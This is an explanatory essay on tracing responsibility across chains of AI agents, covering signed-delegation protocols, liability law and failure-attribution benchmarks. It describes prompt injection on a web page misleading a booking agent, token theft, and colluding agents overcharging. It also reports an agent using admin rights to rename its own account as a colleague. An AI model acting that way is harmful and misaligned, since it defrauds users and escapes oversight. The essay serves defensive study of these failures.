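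In the October draft of *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* (Dalugoda, 2026), the issuer still signs every hop. The draft forbids services to use the token to decide whether to allow an action. The token is only a record for auditors, and a missing one is a reason to investigate afterwards, not to refuse a request.

HDP's most useful feature may be that it keeps the person's request next to each agent's interpretation of it. If the woman asked for 12–15 March and the planning agent's summary has 19–22 March, an auditor can see where the dates changed. But a manipulated agent can write a misleading summary, and the issuer's signature on it will still be valid. As with the linked list, someone can also leave off the last hop without invalidating any earlier signature.

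### Signed by the agent that delegates

In the Agent Identity Protocol (AIP; Prakash, 2026), each delegating agent signs its own delegation. The protocol records the chain in a token made of blocks. The first block sets out the original permission, a spending limit and the maximum number of delegations. When agent B delegates to agent C, B adds a signed block that names C, gives a reason and keeps or narrows the permission. When C finishes, it can add a block with the cost and a hash of the result.

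B signs the delegation, so a thief with only C's key shouldn't be able to forge one from B. But C doesn't sign B's block, so the block can't show that C accepted the task. *AgentCap* (2026) also has the delegating agent sign, and its verifier checks at every hop whether the permission has been withdrawn.

An AIP verifier needs the issuer's public key, which it can get from the issuer's website or, for some short-lived agents, from the identifier itself. It doesn't have to contact an authorization server. If the issuer publishes information about withdrawn keys, the verifier needs a recent copy of that too.

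Valid signatures don't show that each agent stayed within its permission. Suppose A lets B spend up to $400, and B signs a block that lets C spend $4,000. Every signature is valid, so the verifier must also compare the amounts. The March paper reported that the software rejected all 100 attempts to widen a permission, including by raising the budget. But in August, *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Prakash, 2026) changed how tokens express budgets because the old method could not make the intended comparison. The new draft requires a separate check of the permissions at every hop.

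Even with that check, AIP leaves several gaps:

- **Stolen tokens.** Whoever holds a token can use it until it expires. The verifier learns that C received the permission, but not that C is the one presenting it.
- **Total spending.** The limit applies to each token and doesn't go down as agents spend. B could pass its full $400 limit to two booking agents, and both tokens would be valid.
- **False results.** By default, C reports on its own work. B or an outside party can check the result and add a signature, but the protocol doesn't require this.

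Prakash also tried six kinds of attack on the protocol, 100 times each, and all 600 attempts failed. This is little evidence that the protocol would resist other kinds of attack.

In ten runs with a real language model, AIP added an average of 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086%, to tasks that took about 2.7 seconds. That delay is too small to explain why signing is rare. According to the 2025 AI Agent Index, which Dalugoda cites, only one of 30 deployed agent systems signed its requests.

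The table compares how the main schemes handle the hop from B to C, assuming that different companies run the two agents.

| Scheme | Who signs | What a verifier needs | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked list | C's company | The companies' registered public keys | C's company can make a false claim about who delegated |
| Co-signed graph | Both companies | The companies' registered public keys | The two companies can collude |
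| HDP | The issuer | The issuer's public key | The issuer can record something false |
| AIP | B | The issuer's public key and any list of withdrawn keys | C may never have accepted, and someone else may be using the token |

### Checking one signature or all of them

Once the records are signed, each agent can check either its neighbour's signature alone or the whole chain. In *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition*, Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026) built a system that allows either. The user signs the task, a deadline and a list of permitted agents. Each agent then signs a message that contains its work, the remaining task and a hash of the previous message. The final agent returns the full chain with the result, so the user sees every hop instead of only the first.

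An agent that checks only its neighbour's signature can't detect tampering further back. Checking the whole chain lets it reject a damaged one before doing any work. The full check takes longer, but both checks take negligible time compared with running the language model, so Laws and colleagues recommend the full check as the default.

However, a full check doesn't always identify the culprit. Suppose D rejects a message from C because the signature is invalid. Either C sent a bad message or D is lying about what it received, and an auditor who didn't observe the exchange can't tell which. Laws and colleagues therefore blame both. They expect a dishonest agent to appear in more of these disputes over many jobs than the honest agents it deals with.

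If a job should follow a single path and an agent signs two different messages for the same step, those messages together prove that the agent cheated or that someone else has its key. An auditor has to obtain both messages, though, and may need to ask every permitted agent for its copy of the chain. The system can therefore expose some hidden branches but can't prevent them.

### A valid signature on a wrong ticket

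An agent can follow every rule of these protocols and still return a false answer. To catch this, Laws and colleagues gave the signed chains to a language model and asked it to name the malicious agent. Together with the signature checks, the model identified the malicious agent, or a pair of agents that included it, in 98% of cases on average. The figure was 83% when an agent had inserted a false result partway through the job.

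These are good results for teams of four agents, but the model was told that there had been an attack and that at most one agent was malicious. The test therefore doesn't show how often it would accuse an agent when none had cheated. The model also based its verdicts on what the agents had written, which a signature check doesn't assess.

The same limit applies to the output receipts that Liu and Yu propose. If hidden instructions on a web page make the booking agent buy the wrong ticket, an honest runtime will still sign the output, and the signature will show only which company released it.

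## Can responsibility be settled between neighbours alone?

Someone has to pay for the wrong ticket, whoever signed for it. Tomašev and colleagues would let each company settle with its neighbour. In their argument, applied here to the travel booking, A is the company behind the assistant, B the one behind the planning agent, and C the one behind the booking agent.

1. A has a contract with B, and B has one with C. A has no contract with C and may not know that C exists.
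2. A therefore can't inspect C's work or hold C liable, but B can do both.
3. B checks C's work and sends A a signed report on it, together with B's own work.
4. A checks B's work and judges whether B checked C properly.
5. If C's mistake costs A money, A claims it from B, which can't escape by blaming a subcontractor. B then claims it from C.

The company that caused the loss ends up bearing it, although each party has dealt only with its neighbours. Tomašev and colleagues call the checking part of this "transitive accountability via attestation". In their sample report, B states that C's subtask is complete, gives it a quality score of 0.87 and lists the computing time the subtask used.

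There are practical reasons to settle responsibility only between neighbours. B may not want its customer to learn who its supplier, C, is, and the companies may use different monitoring systems. But elsewhere in the paper, B also hands over C's signed attestation, which would reveal C's identity unless C signs under a pseudonym.

These five steps support the conclusion only if B can pay, checks honestly and reports the details that turn out to matter, and if C can pay everyone who claims from it.

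### A loss of $100,000

Suppose A is now a company whose assistant is arranging flights to a staff conference. C buys $100,000 of non-refundable tickets for the wrong week, and B checks the purchase but misses the mistake. A claims the money from B, but B has gone bankrupt. B owes $1 million in all, including A's $100,000, and has $100,000 left. Each creditor gets 10% of what it is owed, so A gets $10,000.

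The administrator winding up B's business can still pursue B's claim against C, but any money recovered is shared among all of B's creditors. If C pays the full $100,000, B's estate grows to $200,000 and A's share to $20,000. A is still $80,000 short, even though C has paid for its entire mistake.

Knowing C's name wouldn't help A much by itself, because the two have no contract and many legal systems make it hard to recover a purely financial loss from a stranger. A would also need a right to claim from C directly, which B could have written into its contract with C.

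| Situation | C pays | A recovers | A loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doesn't know C, and nobody pursues C | $0 | $10,000 | $90,000 |
| A doesn't know C, and B's administrator pursues C | $100,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| A knows C but can't claim from it, and nobody else pursues C | $0 | $10,000 | $90,000 |
| A knows C and claims from it directly | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |

The table assumes that C has the money and that A can prove C was at fault. It leaves out legal costs and the rules that put some creditors ahead of others.

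Money set aside in advance would also solve the problem, without A having to know about C. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an agent deposit a bond before it starts work. The customer can challenge the result within an agreed period by depositing a matching bond, and a panel of people or AI agents decides any dispute that software can't resolve. If B had deposited $100,000, A could have recovered everything.

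Bonds tie up a lot of money, though. B would probably want the same protection from C, so the two companies would lock up $200,000 to cover one possible loss of $100,000, and every further hop would add another $100,000. A also has to notice the mistake within the agreed period. After that, the only penalty under the proposal is a lower reputation score for B, which doesn't matter much if B is bankrupt.

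### Liability firebreaks

In a long chain, the outcome may be far from what the user asked for, and Tomašev and colleagues worry that nobody will be accountable for the difference. They think it unreasonable to expect a user to audit an agent many hops away. They propose liability firebreaks, which are points fixed in the contracts where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. They want stricter firebreaks for actions that nobody can undo, which would include buying non-refundable tickets.

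If B accepts the liability, it becomes an insurer and has to set a price. If the agents below B cause a $100,000 loss in one job out of a thousand, B must charge $100 a job to break even. If they cause one in a hundred jobs, it must charge $1,000. B can't tell which price is right without knowing something about C and the agents working for C, so this arrangement lets A know less about the chain but requires B to know more.

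The value of B's promise is also limited by what B can pay. In the conference example, B already owed A the full $100,000, so a firebreak would have made a difference only if it had also required B to hold insurance or post a bond.

If B instead stops and asks the principal, the principal learns about the next hop before it happens. But too many requests lead to careless approvals, and Tomašev and colleagues also warn of "moral crumple zones", in which a person with little control over the outcome is there mainly to take the blame. A traveller who taps "approve" for a booking company she has never heard of might later be told that she accepted the risk.

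### What B leaves out

A can judge B's checking only from the evidence B provides. If the tickets are obviously wrong and B can pay, A loses little from B's carelessness, because A will notice the mistake and claim compensation from B. Losses that A can't see are more dangerous. Suppose C adds $30 to the price of every ticket, B certifies that the fares were the cheapest available, and they split the extra money, which comes to $300,000 over 10,000 tickets. A never makes a claim, because every ticket is valid and for the right date.

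Signed records don't prevent this, since both companies are willing to sign. Tomašev and colleagues propose that a trusted third party certify B's monitoring. That should expose a company with no proper checks, but a company with good checks could still ignore them for one favoured supplier. To catch the overcharging, an auditor would have to look past B and compare C's prices with the airline's.

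Honest reports can fail A too, because each summary leaves something out. Suppose C tells B that it has booked 100 tickets on the right dates, that two include an overnight stop and that none is refundable. B reports to A, "Flights booked, quality 0.98." The assistant tells the organiser that the flights are booked. If the conference then moves, the organiser won't know the tickets are non-refundable. If each summary has an 80% chance of keeping a particular detail, the detail has a 51% chance of surviving three summaries (0.8³).

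C's own attestation would preserve the detail if B passed it on unchanged. A would then rely on a record of where the work came from instead of B's word.

A small misunderstanding can also spread down a long chain. Tomašev and colleagues point out that current AI agents tend to carry out any request that doesn't trigger a safety rule, so each agent may behave like "an unthinking router" and pass the mistake on. They want agents to question requests that are permitted but ambiguous. Otherwise, B can promise to take responsibility for a job that nobody at B has thought about.

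### When everyone depends on C

Suppose C works for 20 planning companies, and a faulty update leaves each of them owing its customers $100,000. Together they claim $2 million from C, which has only $500,000. Each gets $25,000 back and has to pay the other $75,000 itself. Some companies that looked able to pay may now fail as B did.

A customer might divide its bookings between two planning companies to protect itself, then discover that both use C. Each company knows that it depends on C, but not that its competitors do. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents will tend to fail together if too many delegate to the same few.

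Small losses cause the opposite difficulty. If C overcharges 2,000 customers by $50 each, the total is again $100,000, but no single claim is worth the cost of pursuing it.

Besides accountability between neighbours, Tomašev and colleagues call for "immutable provenance", an unalterable record of who delegated what to whom along the whole chain. Claims would pass from neighbour to neighbour, while auditors could follow every hop. European rules on outsourced services use a similar combination.

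### Data protection law

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Suppose a hospital hires a payroll company, which stores the staff records with a cloud host. Article 28(4) requires the payroll company to impose the same data-protection obligations on the host. If the host doesn't meet them, the payroll company remains fully liable to the hospital. Tomašev and colleagues propose the same rule for B.

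In July 2024 Denmark's data protection authority asked whether the controller in such a chain must identify every sub-processor or only those its own processor hired. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, replied that the controller must identify them all. Under its *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024), the hospital should always have the name, address and contact person of every company in the chain, however low the risk. The payroll company should supply this information without being asked and keep it up to date.

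The board's reasons mostly concern people's rights over their data and the controller's duties, rather than who pays. People have a right to know who received their data, and the EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that this normally means the recipients' actual identities. A controller must also tell recipients when it corrects or erases data, and react quickly if data leaks anywhere along the chain. A footnote covers a chain broken by a company that is "unreachable, unwilling or insolvent". For example, if the payroll company goes bankrupt, the hospital must still be able to contact the cloud host.

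Most checking can still go through neighbours. The hospital may rely on information from the payroll company, but it needs to investigate further if that information looks incomplete or wrong, or if the risk is high. It doesn't have to routinely ask for the payroll company's contract with the host. But the hospital makes the final decision to use the host and remains responsible for that decision.

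This is the board's interpretation, and the board concedes that the provisions it relies on do not explicitly state a duty to know every company. The law firm HSF Kramer writes in *EDPB Opinion How far down the supply chain do controller duties extend* that the opinion appears to place significant additional burdens on controllers.

Those burdens would be awkward for AI agents that choose their helpers during a task. A controller must authorise new sub-processors, either one by one or through a general permission that gives it enough time to object to changes. If an agent finds a new booking service in two seconds, the controller has no time to object. The agent could instead choose from a list the controller had already approved, like the user-signed list of permitted agents in the system built by Laws, Lazou and colleagues.

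### The article that Brussels dropped

Banks and other financial firms in the EU follow separate rules for technology services under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). The act required the EU's three financial supervisory authorities to specify what a firm must assess when its technology provider uses subcontractors for critical or important functions. Article 5 of the draft they submitted in July 2024 would have required contracts that let the firm monitor the supply chain and read the agreements between its provider and the subcontractors, according to Linklaters' *Commission rejects DORA subcontracting rules*.

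The European Commission rejected the draft in January 2025 because of this article. It said DORA had not given the authorities the power to write rules on monitoring the chain. The European Supervisory Authorities (2025) accepted the deletion in March and reminded firms that other DORA provisions on subcontractors still applied. The Commission's objection was about legal powers, so the episode is poor evidence that monitoring the whole chain is too expensive or unnecessary.

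The deleted article also required less than it might seem to. According to Dillon Eustace's *The European Commission rejects the RTS on Subcontracting under DORA*, the draft let a firm rely on information from its provider to monitor the chain, where appropriate.

The final rules kept much of the wider view of the chain. After the rejection, the law firm Pinsent Masons noted that providers would still have to tell a financial firm about subcontractors throughout the chain, but suggested that the authorities might narrow this duty. The final text kept the duty for all subcontractors that support critical or important functions. The introduction to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* (2025) calls it "essential" for firms to identify the overall chain.

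Under the final rules, the provider is responsible for its subcontractors' services and must monitor them. A bank can rely on the provider's risk assessments but remains fully responsible for complying with the law. The provider must tell the bank about material changes in time for it to object, and the bank can end the contract if the provider goes ahead anyway. Subcontractors must give the bank and its regulators the same rights of access and inspection as the provider does. In the conference example, A would have a right to inspect C, though not necessarily to claim money from it.

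The rules also address the risk that everyone depends on C. A bank has to consider whether its provider relies on one or a few subcontractors, and what would happen if one of them failed.

| | Who is liable to A for C's failure | Does A learn who C is? | Who checks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomašev and colleagues' proposal | B | Possibly, from C's attestation | B |
| GDPR, as the EDPB reads it | B | Yes | B, though A must satisfy itself that C is suitable |
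| EU financial rules | B | Yes, if C supports a critical or important function | B, with rights of inspection for A and regulators |

Under the proposal and both legal regimes, B is liable to A for C's failure. The main difference is that the legal regimes give A a clearer right to know who C is. Neither regime requires C to know about A's other suppliers, or every company to read every record.

### The case for provenance at every hop

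Some authors think neighbours need to know more before they begin work. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) borrow their idea of delegation from contract law but check permission against a single graph of the whole chain. In their example, Bob lets an agent act for him for one hour, and the agent tries to open a folder. The system looks for an unbroken line of delegations from the agent back to a person who is allowed to see the folder. It also checks that the agent is working in the right part of the organisation.

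When the hour ends, the agent loses access, and so does any other agent whose permission depended on it. A check between neighbours could miss this, just as an OAuth token can still work after the permission behind it has ended. But Ibrahim and Li assume a central system that all the agents trust and can reach, which is easier to arrange inside one company than across four companies.

Agents that each behave as agreed can also cause harm in combination. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose add-on skills all pass their safety reviews but break regulations when it uses them together. Something similar could happen in the booking if B may reserve several flights while it compares prices, and C may buy any reserved flight before the fare goes up. Together they could buy four tickets when only one is needed,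 although neither has exceeded its instructions.

The contract determines how serious this gap is. If B promised A one ticket, B has broken its promise and has to pay, whatever the cause. If B promised only to take reasonable care, A may have no claim against anybody.

Hu and colleagues would divide responsibility by how much each party contributed to the harm. They define the contribution of party p as

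κ(p, ω, τ) = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ₋ₚ]

where ω is the harm, τ is the sequence of events, and τ₋ₚ is the same sequence with p's relevant decisions neutralised. Suppose the job had a 10% chance of ending with tickets for the wrong week. With a careful planning agent in B's place, the chance would have been 4%, and with a careful booking agent in C's place it would have been 1%. B's contribution is 0.06 and C's is 0.09.

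A party's responsibility is proportional to these numbers if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm. If B and C both could, and no one else is responsible, B bears 40% and C 60%, or $40,000 and $60,000 of a $100,000 loss. Under the neighbours' contracts, B might have passed the entire loss to C, even though a better check by B would have prevented many such mistakes.

Nobody can observe these probabilities directly, so Hu and colleagues expect investigators to estimate them from logs, replays and controlled tests. This would require detailed records from B and C, as well as the order of the hops. A claim against B starts after A has lost the money, but Hu and colleagues also want to use the records while agents are working, so that someone can stop a job before it does irreversible harm. Their preliminary experiments suggest that the probabilities can be estimated at that stage.

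Otsuka and colleagues go further and argue that multi-agent systems will remain "fundamentally unaccountable" without cryptographic proof of provenance at every hop and firm limits on what each agent may do. One reason is that OAuth has no agreed way to follow a task through several delegations. Another is that only 24.4% of organisations in a 2026 survey the paper cites had full visibility of what their agents sent each other.

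"Unaccountable" is too strong for the parties to the contracts. A can recover its money from a solvent B without proof of who authorised C. The argument is much stronger for people outside the chain. Suppose C's agent checks room prices so often that it knocks a small hotel's website offline for a weekend. The hotel has no contract with A, B or C, and can see at best that the traffic came from C. If C has no money, or blames B's instructions, the hotel can't use the contracts to claim against B or A.

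When personal data is misused, Article 82 of the GDPR lets an injured person claim the full damage from any controller or processor that is responsible for it, and that company can then recover the others' shares. Otsuka and colleagues found that no jurisdiction has yet created a liability framework for autonomous AI agents, so the hotel would have to rely on ordinary law and whatever records it could obtain.

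Their remedy doesn't require every company to see the whole chain. They suggest that each agent sign a commitment to both the party that gave it the task and the party it passes the task to. They also want records that are consistent across organisations without exposing each one's internal workings. Matching the logs of different organisations is still an unsolved problem. If it were solved, an investigator could follow C's record to B and B's to A, and the hotel would have more than one company to claim from.

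## Does a full record find the fault and everything it touched?

An investigator who follows the records from C to B to A learns who handled the booking, but not why the tickets are for the wrong week. A pack of tablets normally reaches the pharmacy unchanged, so a list of its owners covers most of its history. Agents are more like a plant that turns lettuce into bagged salad, because each one rewrites the task and adds other material before passing it on.

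### What went in and what came out

The FDA's lot-code rule requires a processor to record which lots went in and which new lot came out. The planning agent, B, needs a similar record. Its inputs include the request from the assistant, A, for 12–15 March, the fares it looked up and the standing instructions from the company that runs it. Its output is the order to the booking agent, C, for 19–22 March. An investigator who had only the output couldn't tell whether B changed the dates or passed on wrong ones from A.

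The record should also link each output to the inputs behind it, which is harder for agents than for a salad plant. Workers at the plant know which boxes of lettuce they emptied into the mixer, but a language model works from its whole context, which is all the text it has been given. Suppose B's context contained both the woman's dates and a hotel's special offer for the following week. The log can show that B had both, but not which one it relied on. The bag of flour from a hundred farms had the same problem, since any of the farms could have been the source.

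Inputs also affect who deserves the blame. Hu and colleagues count what a party should have known as well as what it knew, so a company can't escape responsibility by keeping poor documentation.

### Which agent, and at which step?

Researchers have used language models as investigators to test how much can be learned from a log. Most of them use Who&When, a 2025 benchmark with logs of 184 tasks that teams of agents failed. The tasks are questions that take several steps of research to answer.

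Software assembled the team automatically in 126 of the logs, which typically have about ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code. These logs typically have more than 30 steps, and the longest has 130. For each log, human experts named the agent responsible and the "decisive" step, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. The judge has to name the same agent and step.

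*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges in the original tests identified the right agent 51–54% of the time but the right step only about 13% of the time. On the short logs, a judge that read the whole log at once found the right step 15.9% of the time, compared with 19.1% for random guessing, according to Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*.

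Results improved a lot in 2026. Liao and colleagues trace the error backwards from the wrong answer, choose up to four possible causes and ask whether correcting each one would have made the task succeed. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks how agents used what they received from each other. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simply uses stronger models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, to find the error.

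| Judge | Long logs: agent | Long logs: step | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Early judge, whole log at once | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| Liao and colleagues | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Guo and colleagues | 58.6% | 31.0% | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Best model in each column, Zheng and colleagues | 82.1% | 39.3% | 66.7% | 52.4% |

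The bottom row combines three different models. Its percentages are also consistent with a test on only 28 of the long logs. If so, 39.3% means 11 correct answers, and its lead over the other methods could easily be luck. The improvement since the early judges is much too large to be luck, but the best judges still name the wrong step in about half of the short logs and well over half of the long ones.

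Some of these errors come from the judge, not the log. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of small open models as the models read the logs. With Qwen 7B, the classifier found the right step in 47.6% of the short logs, while the model's own answers were right at most 14.3% of the time. The classifier had the advantage of learning from labelled failures, but the result suggests that a judge's internal activity can contain information about the fault that its answers leave out.

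The Who&When labels are also open to question. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 88 of the logs and placed the start of the error before the official step in 37 of them. The annotator was Claude, Anthropic's language model, rather than a human expert. It was also looking for something slightly different, since the official labels mark the mistake whose correction would have saved the task, which may not be where the error began.

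Wang and colleagues got a firmer result from a simple text search, which showed that a content filter at the model's provider had shut down the orchestrator in 26 of the 58 long logs. The harness, the ordinary software that runs the agents, then issued a final answer that no agent had written. In most of these logs, the agent labeled as at fault is not the orchestrator. That agent's earlier mistake may well have mattered, but a record that lists only agents would leave out the harness, which produced the answer.

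### Planted mistakes are easier to find

One of the highest scores of 2026 is much less impressive than it looks. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to rank the steps of a log by how likely each was to be the decisive mistake. The program found the exact step in 90.9% of 6,257 failures and took about nine milliseconds per log on an ordinary processor.

*Who&When Pro* (2026) created those failures artificially by replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting a mistake, so the correct label is certain. The full collection has 12,326 of them. The same fault-finding method found the right step only 27.1% of the time in a benchmark built by Chen and colleagues, where agents had made the mistakes themselves.

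A planted mistake may stand out for reasons unrelated to the task. When Duan and colleagues removed the task description and masked the content words in the log, their program still found 86.8% of the planted mistakes, so it can hardly have been checking whether the agents' claims were true. It also did badly on systems it hadn't seen in training, where it was right 49.0% of the time overall. Always choosing the last step would have been right 49.4% of the time.

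Test logs can contain clues that identify the planted fault. Guo and colleagues found that in 636 of 811 Magentic-One runs, the planted step was the only one that didn't match the orchestrator's list of instructions, and they deleted that list before testing. Another trained model, *ASCon* (2026), identified the right agent 81.6% of the time and the right step 63.9% of the time on its main test. When Duan and colleagues trained and tested it on natural failures, it found the right step 18.8% of the time.

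Natural failures are the better guide to a real dispute. A judge can currently help an investigator decide where to look first, but it isn't accurate enough to decide automatically who pays. On the short Who&When logs, Duan and colleagues' top three suspects included the labelled step 77.8% of the time, but their first choice was right only 37.5% of the time.

### Full logs against partial ones

Who&When records what each agent produced but not everything it received. Chen and colleagues concluded that in at least 21% of its cases, a developer couldn't reliably identify the fault from outputs alone, so they built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failures in three agent systems.

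For every step, the log holds the agent's name, its complete input, its output and, where available, the raw exchange with any tool. It also includes general information about the system, such as each agent's configuration and the program code. Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the record to see how much worse the judge did:

| What the judge could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
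| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Everything except system information | 57% | 23% |
| Everything except inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The paper's headline figure, a 76% improvement, is the relative gain in step accuracy from 17% to 30%. With the fuller log, the judge found the right step in about 13 more cases out of every hundred. The judge was also given the correct answer to each task. Without that answer, its accuracy with the full log fell to 59% for the agent and 26% for the step. Needing the correct answer matters less for the wrong ticket, since the woman knows which dates she asked for.

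Even the outputs-only version listed every step in order, with the agent's name. In the terms Golan and colleagues use for food traceability, the logs had the same depth and differed in breadth. A judge who saw every hop but only its output found the right step about one time in six. The experiment therefore supports recording more about each hop. It doesn't show how well a judge would do with full details of only the adjacent hops, because Chen and colleagues never removed any hops.

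They also ran each system themselves, so they could read everything. In the travel booking, an investigator would have to get the inputs from several companies, including the instructions each company wrote for its own agent.

Replaying the job helps a little more. Step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3% when the judge could rerun the system from a suspected step and see whether a change made a difference. *Verifying the Verifiers* gave judges different levels of access to failed software-engineering tasks and asked them to classify the cause. The best judge, which could run the code itself, reached an agreement score of 0.83 with human annotators, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.93 among the humans themselves. But the benefit of running code depended on the model, and many real jobs can't be rerun; the flight to Lisbon, for example, may have sold out by the time anyone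 investigates.

### Knowing the path or checking the handover

One team of agents had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake went into the final answer. A perfect record of the path would show that the answer came from a correct calculation, which could make the answer look more reliable than it was.

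Guo and colleagues use this case to distinguish the source of information from how an agent used it. Their method first estimates which earlier steps each step relied on. It then checks whether, in the most important handovers, the receiving agent kept the meaning, treated a guess as a fact or ignored part of the task. Finally, a judge reads the whole log together with these findings and chooses the decisive step.

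They tested the stages separately:

| What the judge had besides the log | Long Who&When logs | Short Who&When logs | Planted errors in Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.1% | 50.0% | 78.7% |
| A map of which step relied on which | 27.6% | 51.6% | 78.4% |
| The map and the handover checks | 31.0% | 54.0% | 80.9% |

The map alone helped in two of these columns and slightly hurt in the third, while the checks helped in all three. The gains are small, and on the long logs each stage added only two correct answers. But across four sets of logs, adding the checks to the map corrected 34 answers and made only five correct ones wrong.

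Guo and colleagues' method checks at most two sources for each step. For a log with 33 steps, that means at most 63 pairs of an earlier and a later step, out of 528 possible pairs (33 × 32 / 2). In three of four comparisons, this did at least as well as checking every pair. Running the whole method on 1,228 failed jobs cost about $1.90.

A handover check compares what an agent received with what it did next, so it needs little beyond what the agent and its neighbour already have. B could check C this way before paying for the tickets. However, the judge in these tests had the entire log even when assessing a single handover, so we can't tell from the results how much accuracy it would lose with only the two neighbours' records.

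Checks during the job might prevent more harm than a better investigation afterwards. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs and found that 72% contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. In the Lisbon trip, that evidence would be the woman's original dates, if C's instructions still included them when it bought the ticket.

### Fault depends on who was supposed to check

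Suppose B changes the dates by mistake, and C, which is supposed to compare every order with the original request, fails to do so. Under the Who&When definition, B made the decisive mistake, because it was the earliest one whose correction would have saved the booking. Chen and colleagues would blame C, because in their view the booking could still have been saved until C missed the check.

Both rules are reasonable, and a log can't establish which one to apply. It can only show that B changed the dates and that C had the original request. The record should also include C's instructions or contract, because they determine whether C was supposed to check the dates against the request. Experts can disagree even when they use the same rule. Before they discussed their answers, Chen and colleagues' annotators had an agreement score of 0.72 on which agent was at fault and 0.64 on which step.

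Early mistakes seem to be especially hard to find in some systems. In Magentic-One, Chen and colleagues' judge identified 8% of the decisive steps that fell in the first third of the log, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. The other two systems showed no such pattern. In the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the typical error occurred 18% of the way through, so it had plenty of time to spread.

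### One faulty agent, 84 others

Suppose a planning agent gets the dates wrong in everything it passes on. It calls four agents, each of those calls four more, and each of those calls four more. The mistake reaches 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 agents.

With adjacent-hop records, an investigator asks the faulty agent which agents it called, then asks those four, then asks the 16 they name, for a total of 21 parties in three rounds. The third round identifies the final 64 agents, but the investigator would have to ask them too, to be sure they called no others. Software could answer each question in seconds, but a company that wants its lawyers to see the request first may need days.

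Missing records do a lot of damage here. If one of the first four agents doesn't answer, the 20 agents below it stay hidden. If each of the 21 parties has usable records 90% of the time, and gaps occur independently, the investigator can expect to find

4 × 0.9 + 16 × 0.9² + 64 × 0.9³ ≈ 63

of the 84 agents. The other 21 carry on with the wrong dates.

If every agent reports to a common store under one task identifier, a single query finds all 84 agents the mistake reached. The query also returns agents in the same job that the mistake never reached, so each entry must also record its parent. Without a common store, the investigator still has to find out which companies to ask.

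A token that lists earlier actors is good for tracing a fault back to its source but almost useless for tracing it forward. Even with nothing hidden, the token of one of the last 64 agents lists only the agents above it: the two in between, the faulty agent and any that came before that. The other 81 affected agents are missing. The faulty agent's own token lists none of the 84, because the authorization server issued it before the agent had called any others.

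The signed records in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* have the same limit. Each chain is a single path from the first agent to the last. The prototype gives the paths no shared identifier, so an investigator would have to obtain 64 separate paths and work out where they overlap.

The mistake may also affect many jobs. If the planning agent handled 500 jobs like this before anyone noticed, agents would have passed the mistake on 42,000 times under 500 different task identifiers. Investigators would have to start from the agent or its software version and collect the task identifiers from there. A software version is the closest thing agents have to a lot code, since every job that ran on a faulty update may share the fault.

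A faulty agent can affect agents it never gave a task to. It returns its results to the agent that called it, and it may save a false fact in shared memory, where another agent finds it a week later. Wang and colleagues warn that another agent can reuse such an assumption and change an outside system because of it. A record of delegations doesn't include the route through shared memory. To trace it, an investigator needs to know what each agent read, which also helps find the original fault.

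### Recalling a permission

Revocation, which means cancelling the permissions that let agents act, is the counterpart of a food recall. A recall requires people to search the shelves, but if every service checks a token before accepting it, one change at the source can stop all 84 agents at their next request.

The change may not reach every service. In *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry*, each verifier keeps its own list of trusted keys and can remove a stolen one, but the prototype has no durable mechanism for sharing that removal with the other verifiers. If the 84 agents deal with 30 companies, all 30 must hear about the problem and act on it, unless the tokens expire first.

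Revoking an agent's access also stops only what hasn't happened yet. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to get information from a colleague called Alex Turner. Logged in as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Revoking its access would have ended the waiting, but the account would have kept the wrong name.

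Returning an agent to an earlier state has similar limits. Wang and colleagues judged that it would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56 runs, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. A restored agent may also repeat actions it had already completed, including payments. Cleaning up properly requires a list of everything the agents did to the outside world, and agent software often doesn't keep one. With that list, A would know which airline to ask for a refund on the wrong tickets.

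### Twelve days in August

Thieves put revocation to the test in 2025. Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the company Salesloft, talks to visitors on other companies' websites and passes their details to the sales team. To do this, it held OAuth tokens for its customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores sales and support records, and at other services. Google's security researchers and its subsidiary Mandiant pieced together what happened when someone stole those tokens:

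| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | Intruders have access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site for storing program code |
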